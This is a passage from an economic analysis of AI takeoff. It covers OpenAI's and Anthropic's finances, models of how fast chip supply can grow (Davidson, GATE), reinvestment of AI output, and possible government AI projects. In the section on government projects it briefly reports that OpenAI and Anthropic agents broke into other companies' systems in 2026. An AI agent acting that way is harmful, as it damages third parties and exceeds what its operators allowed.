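OpenAI thus plans to raise its spending by about 80% while relying less on investors, which works only if sales triple. If 2027 revenue were 20% below plan, OpenAI would need $61 billion from investors instead of $40 billion, or would have to cut its spending by about 14%. In early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, which would cover only half of the cash it expects to burn in 2027. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which gives no source.

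Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing in November raised more than $100 billion. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the contracts counted in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* total about $637 billion. Even the lower figure is more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The contracts run for years, so Anthropic doesn't need the money now, but it can pay without returning to investors only if its sales keep growing quickly.

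### Revenue as a forecast of capability

The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast what AI will be able to do. It associates a tenfold increase in revenue with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In symbols:

gain in points = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue / old revenue)

OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $118 billion a year in late 2026, based on OpenAI's annualised revenue and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If AI able to do most jobs would earn $10 trillion a year, about 85 times as much, the rule would put it about 29 points above today's AI. A forecaster could then extrapolate revenue to estimate when such AI will arrive.

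This method is attractive because customers pay for useful work, whereas a benchmark may test skills that nobody needs. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much compute a company has available to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Applied to a single company, the rule would imply a gain of 5.8 points in one quarter and 2.5 in the next, but AI progress is unlikely to have slowed by more than half in three months. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn would imply no progress.

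The method may work better over several years and for the whole industry, because some of these fluctuations cancel out. Even then the rule can't hold indefinitely, since three more tenfold increases, a gain of only 45 points, would take the two companies' revenue to $118 trillion, nearly all of today's GWP. The rule also treats revenue as a sign of capability when it is partly a cause, because sales pay for the compute that trains the next AI. If investors stopped funding AI, revenue might keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing systems, and the forecast would not reflect the slowdown in training.

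### How much revenue would be enough?

Take the $755 billion of capex that Wachter and Wachter forecast for 2026. Suppose that the equipment loses all its value evenly over five years and investors want a 10% return. In the first full year it has to earn

755 / 5 + 0.10 × 755 = 151 + 75.5 ≈ $226 billion

in gross profit, meaning sales minus running costs such as electricity and staff, but before any allowance for wear. The requirement falls slightly each year as the equipment loses value. A steady $199 billion a year for five years would also give investors exactly 10%.

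This requirement covers only one year's purchases. If the companies spent $755 billion every year, after five years they would own equipment of five different ages. They would then need $755 billion a year to cover the loss in value and another $226 billion for investors, or about $980 billion in total.

AI revenue is still well short of these amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $118 billion a year before costs, about half of the $226 billion. Goldman estimates that users will have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for hyperscalers to earn strong returns, according to Al Bayan. That is more than eight times the two companies' current revenue, although cloud companies also sell AI products. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, as OpenAI expects its own to do in 2027, it would reach $1 trillion in about two years.

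Goldman's $1 trillion and the $980 billion measure different things, because hyperscalers receive only part of what users pay. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 trillion of user spending would give data centre owners about $550 billion before running costs. That could pay for one year of capex at the 2026 level, but not five.

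Spending up to 2025 looks better when compared with cloud sales. Annualised revenue at Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses rose by about $157 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The three companies spent $288 billion on capex in 2025, and to earn a 10% return they would need about $86 billion of gross profit from it in the first year. They would reach that if they kept 55% of the extra revenue after running costs. Based on the guidance that Fitzgerald collected, they plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, which would require $177 billion of gross profit, more than the whole increase in revenue over the past year.

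Some of that cloud revenue also comes from investors. Much of the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 will presumably go to renting compute, and the cloud companies count that money as revenue.

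## How fast money can be turned into compute

A company that has raised money for more compute still needs someone to make the chips. Extra spending buys extra chips if chipmakers can expand production, but otherwise buyers bid against each other for the same chips and prices rise. For example, if spending doubles while factories make only 50% more chips, each chip costs 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 times as much.

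Davidson limits how fast chip production can grow, however much buyers offer, while GATE lets the planner buy chips as fast as it likes, but at a steeply rising cost.

### Davidson's evidence for 22%

Davidson estimated how fast chip production could grow after a wake-up by looking mainly at cases where demand was not the main limit on growth.

| Evidence | Continuous growth rate | Davidson's reading |
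|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC | 14% in 2011–2021, 29% in 2019–2021 | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory, 2–5 years | 14–35% if the number of factories doubles in that time | 10–25% |

The midpoints of the last column average (22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3 ≈ 22%.

None of this evidence closely matches the case Davidson wants to forecast. TSMC could grow by taking customers and engineers from rivals, which the whole industry can't do. TSMC's workforce grew only 8% a year, and he doubts that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. Wartime governments converted existing factories to make munitions, but nobody can convert an ordinary factory to make advanced chips. Construction time is the weakest evidence, because it limits how soon new factories open, not how many of them firms can build at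 once.

Davidson also leaves out price rises. TSMC's revenue would grow if it just charged more, although he notes that its capital expenditure grew 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggests real expansion. He accepts in the *Takeoff speeds report* that strong demand could raise the cost of running AI, but doesn't analyse by how much.

### GATE's adjustment costs

Measured against the existing stock of compute, the formula for adjustment costs in *GATE* is

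s = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χa)

- s is the money spent on compute in a year, divided by what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices.
- x is the compute added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock.
- χ, the exponent, sets how steeply costs rise. The default is 4.
- a, the timescale, sets how slowly the stock can expand before costs become serious. The default is 2 years.

For very small expansions, s is about equal to x, so nearly all the money goes to chips. For very large expansions, s grows with the fourth power of x, so doubling the added compute takes about sixteen times the money.

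*GATE* illustrates this with quadratic costs (χ = 2) and a timescale of one year. If the planner then invests 100% of the value of the existing stock in a year, about 70% of the money is supposedly lost. The formula gives a different answer. With those settings it becomes

1 = x + x²/2, so x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73,

which means that 73% of the money turns into compute and 27% is lost. The illustration probably confuses the share lost with the share kept. With the default settings, the loss really is large, at 63%.

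| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Money needed, as a share of the stock's value | Share of the money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 25% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% |
| 50% | 188% | 73% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 90% |

The 30% row shows a flaw in the formula. Chips in GATE lose 30% of their capacity a year, so the planner has to add 30% just to keep the stock constant. Under the formula, this replacement counts as expansion and costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. Better chips also count as expansion. If a factory makes the same number of chips but each is twice as powerful, x doubles and the cost per chip goes up, even though the factory has not grown.

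The default timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. The exponent is a judgment. *GATE* uses quadratic costs for ordinary capital and assumes that chip production is considerably harder to expand because its supply chain is complex.

In GATE, money spent on adjustment costs is lost to the economy, which is another simplification. In reality, when a shortage raises chip prices, the extra money goes to chipmakers and memory suppliers, who can use it to build factories.

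### How much compute the money bought

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak computing power of an H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled that year, so it started at about 6.7 million and grew by about 13.3 million. That increase was 2.7 times the increase in 2024, which was therefore about 4.9 million.

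This is enough for a rough test of both assumptions:

- **Davidson.** Growth of 22% in chips and 28% in FLOP per dollar would raise new compute by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, from 4.9 to 8.1 million. The stock would have grown 2.2-fold. Even at 40% growth in chips, which he would have found surprising, it would have grown only 2.5-fold.
- **GATE.** At its price of $30,000 for an H100, the starting stock was worth about $200 billion. If all $381 billion of the five largest cloud companies' capex in 2025 had gone on compute, the formula implies that the stock would have grown 1.6-fold, before any retirements.

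Both are too low, and GATE is much further off. Under its formula, tripling the stock in a year would cost about twelve times the ordinary price of the chips. At $30,000 each, 13.3 million H100-equivalents would cost $400 billion, which is close to what the five companies spent. The comparison is rough, because other firms also bought chips and much of the capex went on buildings, but a twelvefold price increase would still have been obvious. The $30,000 may already include some premium for scarcity.

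This error is hard to see in GATE's default simulation because the simulation starts with too little compute. The default starting stock can perform 10^28 FLOP a year, which is worth only $10 billion at the model's price of 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. The modellers chose a low figure because AI developers can't use all of the world's theoretical computing power. From that small base, the default spending of $200 billion a year makes compute grow at a continuous rate of about 98% a year, close to the 110% that tripling every year implies, even though the planner loses 94% of the money. This illustrates Epoch AI's warning in its documentation that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones.

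A one-year comparison favours Davidson's assumption because it starts from the high output of 2024, but the gap widens over several years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also finds some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a continuous rate of 92% a year. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have in the past, the quantity of chips is growing at a continuous rate of about 65% a year, three times Davidson's rate.

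The number of chips sold has also grown fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 470,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 and at least 1.2 million a year later. More than a quarter of the later chips were H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's computing power, but sales of the other chips still nearly doubled. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the compute they supplied doubled.

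### Memory, packaging and processors

AI chip production has grown quickly partly by taking capacity from other products. A finished AI chip combines a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore get up to eight times as many processors without new factories, if they outbid the makers of phones and computers. But there is almost no memory or packaging left for them to take from other products, so suppliers have to build more capacity for both.

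Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three inputs as in tight supply since 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. New compute still grew 2.7-fold in 2025, which suggests that suppliers can relieve a shortage of this kind fairly quickly.

Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, reports that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Spending on memory rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025.

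Spending on memory and the amount of new compute both grew by a factor of about 2.7 in 2025, so the memory cost of a given amount of compute hardly changed, despite the appearance of inflation. Packaging and other parts became a smaller share of the total. The larger price rises seem to have come in 2026, after these figures end.

### Power and installation

Chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to what New York state uses. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power capacity roughly tripled each year while its compute roughly quadrupled, so each gigawatt supported about a third more compute every year. If the whole industry improves at that pace and chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the power added each year must nearly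 double.

There is little sign that a power shortage left many chips unused through the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. This is weak evidence about whether power was short, because a firm waiting for a grid connection may delay the delivery of its chips.

When sales grow this fast, even a short delay in installing chips leaves a large share of them unused. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if companies took one quarter to install new chips, and about 12 million if they took two. A model that treats chips as usable when buyers pay for them could therefore overstate the compute in use by up to two-thirds.

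### How much of the capex was inflation?

In 2025, the five companies' capex grew by a factor of 1.7 and the world's new compute by a factor of 2.7, so a dollar of capex bought about 60% more compute than in 2024, well above the usual 30% improvement. The extra improvement probably came partly from companies putting more of their budgets into chips.

Prices seem to have risen more in 2026. The hourly rent of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI, which thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. But data-centre owners buy their chips, and purchase prices may have risen less than rents.

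Comparing spending with compute also gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase in capex comes from higher prices. The five companies plan to spend about $795 billion in 2026, 2.1 times as much as in 2025. If new compute grows 2.5-fold, each dollar will buy 1.2 times as much compute as in 2025, instead of the usual 1.3 times. Compute would then cost about 8% more than it would have with normal progress in chips, which would account for about $60 billion, or 15%, of the increase in capex.

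That estimate is very sensitive to the growth of compute. If new compute grew only 2.2-fold in 2026, inflation would account for more than a third of the increase.

Meta's figures fit the lower estimate better. In April, Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of the rise to component costs, especially memory, according to the Greek trade publication Infocom. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $135 billion in 2026, so the $5–10 billion he attributed to components is 8–16% of the planned increase. The share could be higher, because Meta may already have allowed for some price rises in its original forecast.

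Some of the extra spending on memory also bought better performance. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a FLOP count leaves out. An analyst who counted only FLOP would mistake part of this improvement for inflation.

### Buying a larger share

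OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by outbidding other users of compute. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. The deal gives Anthropic a lot of compute without requiring new chips.

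If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their share of the hardware each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling their compute each year, capital spending would then have to more than double annually, which would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

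### Which assumption fits better?

Davidson's assumption is closer to what has happened, although 22% has been much too low for AI chips. That figure could still prove right for all chips together, or for AI chips once they have taken most of the capacity that now serves phones and computers. A modeller should probably start with growth well above 40% a year and lower it as AI chips take over that capacity.

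The assumption in *GATE* that faster growth gradually raises prices is also sensible, and the rise in rents supports it, but the size of the cost is wrong. With quadratic costs and a timescale of about half a year, tripling the stock in a year would raise the average price by 30%, similar to the rise in rents. Both settings are outside the ranges that *GATE* gives as plausible.

These conclusions depend on chip counts that are partly inferred from prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company revenue, reported shipments and estimated average prices. If buyers paid more than Epoch AI assumed, it may have counted some price rises as extra chips, although Nvidia's shipment figures limit that error for the largest supplier. Epoch AI also uses a single price for each type of chip, so its spending estimates can't show whether the same chip became more expensive. To separate prices from quantities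 properly, researchers would need contract prices for identical chips over time and records of when each data centre received power and switched on its chips.

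## Reinvesting what AI produces

So far, investors and older businesses such as advertising have paid for most AI chips. Late in takeoff, AI's own output could pay for them. AI workers (copies of AI systems that do jobs people do now) would add to world output, people would spend part of that output on more chips, and those chips would run more AI workers.

Ordinary growth has no such loop, because firms can't buy a larger population the way they buy machines. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Each new machine therefore adds less than the last, until investment only replaces what wears out. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes an earlier, Malthusian age in which labour was in effect reproducible and land was the bottleneck. In *GATE*, automation gradually lets the economy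 accumulate labour as it does machines.

### The simplest case

Suppose that each dollar of chips yields v dollars of output a year, that people reinvest a share s of this output in chips, and that a share δ of the chips wears out. The stock of chips, K, then changes by

dK/dt = s × v × K − δ × K,

so it grows at the rate sv − δ. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same equation for machines that can build machines. They interpret their version of v as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

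If v = 1, s = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, chips worth $1 trillion yield $1 trillion of output in a year. Of that output, $500 billion buys new chips, while $250 billion of old chips wears out, so the stock ends the year at $1.25 trillion. Growing 25% a year, it doubles in just over three years and is about nine times as large after ten. If v falls to 0.5, reinvestment only replaces the worn-out chips and growth stops.

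### When AI output becomes abundant

A constant v is plausible only if AI can do all work. Otherwise v falls as AI output grows, because the tasks that still need people limit the value of additional output. Cheaper chips raise v. If a dollar buys 30% more compute every year and compute stays as useful as before, v rises from 1 to 1.3 to 1.69 over two years, and growth rises from 25% to 40% to 60%.

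The table combines the two effects, again with s = 0.5 and δ = 0.25.

| Fall in v each time compute doubles | Constant chip prices: growth stops when compute reaches | Chips improve 30% a year: growth approaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 20% | 8.6 times its starting level | 126% a year |
| 40% | 2.6 times | 43% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 30% a year |

The reinvested share affects the stock's long-run growth rate only if AI can do nearly everything, as in the first row. In the other rows, a higher share gives the economy more compute, but v then falls further, and compute eventually grows only as fast as cheaper chips allow. Doubling s in the 40% row makes the stock 2.6 times as large but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

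GATE's default settings imply a steep fall in v while much work still needs people. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and people do the other half, and the supply of AI labour then rises tenfold. With the default strength of bottlenecks (a substitution parameter of −0.65), output roughly doubles if ordinary capital keeps pace. But AI's share of labour income drops from 50% to 18%, so AI earns 22% less in total, even with ten times as much compute. This means v falls by about 54% with each doubling of compute, which is worse than in the last row of the table.

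So adding more copies of an AI that can do half of all tasks soon stops paying for itself. The loop becomes powerful when training also extends AI to the remaining tasks, which raises v again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find the same pattern in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, using a model where AI takes over a constant percentage of tasks each year. Growth is slow at first and becomes extremely fast towards the end, because the last tasks automated were holding back all the others.

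### How the two models set the share

In the Full Takeoff Model, the share of world output spent on compute rises at a preset rate until it reaches 10%, so when AI increases output, spending on compute grows too.

The link between AI's output and further investment is weak during takeoff. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology were held fixed. Multiplying compute budgets by four would cover only 0.6 of the four orders of magnitude in the best-guess gap. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, AI automation as a whole shortens takeoff from about twelve years to about five, but most of that reduction probably comes from AI's help with research.

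Near-term GDP forecasts also imply that reinvesting a fixed share of GDP would do little to speed the growth of compute budgets. In the modest scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. A fixed share would raise the growth of compute budgets by the same amount. Even the Anthropic Institute's highest scenario, in which AI adds 32.4% to US GDP in 2030, would add only about seven points a year to that growth if the gain built up evenly over four years.

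The 10% ceiling would matter more after takeoff. If a quarter of all chips wore out each year, spending 10% of world output on chips would expand the stock by 25% a year only if world output were five times the value of the stock.

GATE has no ceiling apart from output itself. Its planner invests until chips earn only the required return, which is 5% plus 1.45 times the growth of consumption. In the simplest case, chips return 75% a year after wear. Solving

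0.75 = 0.05 + 1.45 × growth

gives growth of 48% a year. The planner must also replace the quarter of the chips that wears out, so s = 0.48 + 0.25 = 0.73. The share in GATE's own simulations starts much lower, at 24% of GWP, because AI can't yet do most work and rapid expansion is expensive.

### The case for a high share

If AI could do all work, much of the world's $50 trillion wage bill might go to paying for AI instead. If chip owners received half of the wage bill and reinvested half of what they received, they would spend $12.5 trillion a year, or about 10% of gross world product. That share matches the ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model, and the amount is 17 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

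Moving income from workers to owners could raise the share reinvested, because people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models automation as redirecting wages to the households that control AI. Each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI is invented, so a household that expects this has a reason to save more now.

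Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how high the share would need to be for explosive growth, which they define as GWP growth of at least 30% a year. They let the economy buy both AI workers and ordinary capital, and hold technology constant. If c is the cost of an AI worker as productive as the average American, their result implies

v = 0.30 × (150,000 / c)^0.7,

where v is now the yearly output from each dollar invested in the best mix of AI workers and ordinary capital. They estimate c at about $15,000, assuming that AI software needs as much computation as a human brain, around 10^15 operations a second. That makes v about 1.5, so a reinvested share of 20% is enough for 30% growth if wear is negligible. If 30% of the stock wears out each year, which is GATE's rate for chips, the share has to be 40%. Western countries have saved 20% of their income in the past, and some East Asian countries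 40%.

Their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker was probably too low when they made it. They assume a $30,000 chip that performs 4,000 trillion operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, which is enough for 1.6 brains. With the $30,000 they allow for energy, the total is $60,000, or $37,500 per AI worker. But if chips have since become 30% more cost-effective each year, the figure is now about $17,000, close to their estimate.

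The brain estimate matters more. If a brain is equivalent to 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and v is only 0.3. Reinvesting 40% would not replace equipment that wore out at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in this case at 2023 prices, but they expect chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective over the 10 to 20 years they think capable AI might take to arrive. They also leave out the robots that manual work would require, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each.

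### What could hold the loop back

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a finite gain in output even with unlimited AI labour on every automated task. The size of the gain depends on how much work is left to people. If 10% of tasks remain and bottlenecks are moderate, output rises 100-fold. If 25% remain and bottlenecks are severe, it rises eightfold, or only 11% a year over twenty years. They think the severe case is unlikely, although many tasks could stay unautomated if people still have to supervise unreliable AI.

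Natural resources seem less restrictive for now. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. In their model, a 5% share keeps growth from accelerating without limit, but full automation still raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold. Building ordinary capital fast enough may be harder. China's economy grew about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. In its best years it grew about 15%, which is half the rate that explosive growth requires.

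**Consumers who prefer to spend.** People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. This slows the reinvestment loop but probably doesn't stop it. In the simplest case, raising GATE's parameter from 1.45 to 3, which makes the household much less willing to wait, lowers the best share to reinvest from 73% to 48%. At an extreme value of 10, the share is 32% and the stock still grows 7% a year. Trammell and Korinek show that while machines keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Reinvestment also depends on who owns the chips, since retired owners may spend most of their income.

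**Taxes and redistribution.** In the simplest case, a 50% tax on all the income from chips would stop growth if the government spent the money on consumption. Owners would keep 50 cents per dollar of chips and reinvest 25 cents, just enough to replace worn-out chips. A 50% tax on profits, which lets owners deduct wear, would leave growth of about 6%. If wages fell, governments would face strong pressure to redistribute, which seems more likely to slow the loop than a general loss of interest in saving. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of the transfers people saved.

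**Gains that owners can't capture.** Competition may push the price of AI work down to its cost. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, that cost is 40 cents a year per dollar of equipment. If chips earned only that much, owners would have to reinvest 25 of the 40 cents, or 62.5%, to replace what wears out. Customers would get the rest of the benefit, and could save some of it and lend it to chip buyers. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both draw AI budgets from total output, so in those models the gains that owners don't capture still help to pay for chips.

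Research is more exposed to this problem. An innovator earns extra profits only until somebody develops something better. In some of the growth models that Trammell and Korinek review, automating research shortens the time those profits last, so firms invest less in research and growth may not speed up.

### Has the loop begun?

Trammell and Korinek, in a September 2025 revision, find little sign of this loop in economic data. Output growth is not rising, and capital's share of income has risen only modestly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. One of them also examined the supply chains for robots and computers and found little evidence that machines had begun to drive their own production. They report, however, that capital's share of spending on AI research is growing at an accelerating pace, so an early form of the loop may exist there.

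Their data end before the capex surge of 2026, but rising investment doesn't show that AI's output is paying for it. The past year's increase in cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google was about 55% of their 2025 capex, which suggests a v of about 0.55. If they reinvested all of that revenue, the stock would grow by 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, or 30% a year. If running costs took 45% of the revenue, it would grow by only 5%.

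Assuming the same rate of wear, the five companies' capital stock is on course to grow by about 64% in 2026, so at least half of that growth depends on money from elsewhere. The estimate of v is rough and probably too high, because not all cloud revenue comes from AI or from paying customers outside the industry.

Trammell and Korinek caution that a takeoff driven by automated research might give little warning in economic data. This is a reasonable point about a feedback loop that runs mainly through software. A loop that runs through output should be easier to see, because AI's earnings would have to cover a growing share of the cost of new chips before the loop could sustain itself.

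## How much a government could add

Nearly all the AI spending described so far is private. Davidson's wake-up also includes governments, and a state can raise more money than any company. Whether this would speed up takeoff depends on how the state spends the money, since buying scarce chips may only take them from other buyers.

### Past mobilisations

People who want a government AI programme usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Each cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). NASA's total budget peaked at about twice that share.

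Wars cost far more. *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett, 2010) estimates that the Second World War took 35.8% of U.S. GDP in 1945. The estimate covers only the rise in Army and Navy spending above its pre-war average, and excludes interest, veterans' benefits and aid to allies. The table converts these shares into dollars using 2026 GDP of $31.5 trillion. The figure for federal research comes from the economists Gruber and Johnson, quoted in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*.

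| Effort | Peak share of US GDP | Same share of GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal energy research, 1980 | 0.1% | $32 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $126 billion |
| Apollo, 1966 | 0.4% | $126 billion |
| All federal research and development, 1964 | About 2% | $630 billion |
| Vietnam War, 1968 | 2.3% | $725 billion |
| Capex of five technology companies, 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% | $755 billion |
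| Second World War, 1945 | 35.8% | $11.3 trillion |

Private AI capex is thus already six times as large as a Manhattan Project. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier calculates that the entire lunar effort, including the robotic missions and the Gemini flights, would have cost $702 billion in 2019 at the same share of GDP. US GDP has grown by nearly half since then, so the equivalent today is about $1 trillion, roughly what the five companies may spend in 2027 alone.

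Only a wartime effort would far exceed what companies are spending, and the Congressional Research Service's comparison of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and federal energy research suggests why such efforts are rare. The first two each responded to a foreign threat with one clear goal, and the government itself was the customer. Energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and needed private buyers for its results, and its spending peaked at a quarter of the share of GDP that the other two reached. Spending on all three fell about as quickly as it had risen. A government that saw AI as a weapon might therefore spend far more than one that saw it as a way to raise productivity, but a modeller shouldn't assume that it would keep spending at that rate.

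### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a national project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extrapolates the size of training clusters, the groups of connected chips on which developers train AI. He expects the compute in the largest cluster to roughly triple each year and total AI investment to double.

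| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Its power use | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

Aschenbrenner says these calculations are rough, but his investment figure for 2026 was, if anything, too low, since UBS expects about twice as much. The last row is much harder to believe, because spending $8 trillion would take a quarter of today's US GDP and a 100-gigawatt cluster would need more than 20% of American electricity production. He suggests that a national consortium might have to build that cluster, although he thinks one costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI.

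Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* argues for government control mainly because companies can't protect their AI from Chinese spies and no chief executive should command what it expects to be a decisive weapon, rather than because of money. It predicts that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

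Aschenbrenner offers two precedents for how quickly this could happen. Early in the Covid pandemic, Congress went from near-indifference to appropriating more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The government was slower to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, and in between the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant.

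So far Washington looks more like it did in 1940. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself, to help change minds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that coordinates federal policy, has 120 days from early October to recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Its advice is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

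That still leaves time for Aschenbrenner to be right. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* finds his premises about scaling and military importance believable, but argues that rapid AI progress doesn't by itself mean the state must take over the laboratories. A government could get the weapons it wants by buying AI from companies, as it already buys aircraft.

### How large a run could the state reach?

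In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an American national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private chips and total investment in compute reached a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Such a run would be 500 times the size of the largest one when the estimate was made and 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4.

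One version of the calculation starts from the budget. NASA's peak share of GDP would be $244 billion a year. If 80% of that bought hardware for three years, and hardware became 30% more cost-effective each year, the project would own the equivalent of

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $780 billion

of hardware at 2025 performance. Each dollar of it performs 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, or twice that in a less precise number format. Running everything for 100 days at 40% of capacity gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The other version extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

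The project in this estimate would spend about $230 billion a year, close to what Epoch AI expected companies to spend anyway if their purchases kept following the trend. It therefore adds hardly any money, and gets ahead of the trend by combining everyone's chips in one training run.

The largest run in early 2025 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, a tenth of the national run. Epoch AI estimates that consolidation alone would give the leading project 4 to 5 times as much compute, or about a year of progress. The remaining factor of about two would have to come from using more of the project's chips for the one run.

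Companies' chip purchases have since exceeded these assumptions. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold this year, the world's stock will rise from about 20 million to 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. American owners would need only half of that stock to reach 27 million, a year earlier than Epoch AI projected.

Power for a single site would be harder to find than chips. Epoch AI puts the requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, nearly four times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch still considers this feasible, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Training across several sites would ease the problem.

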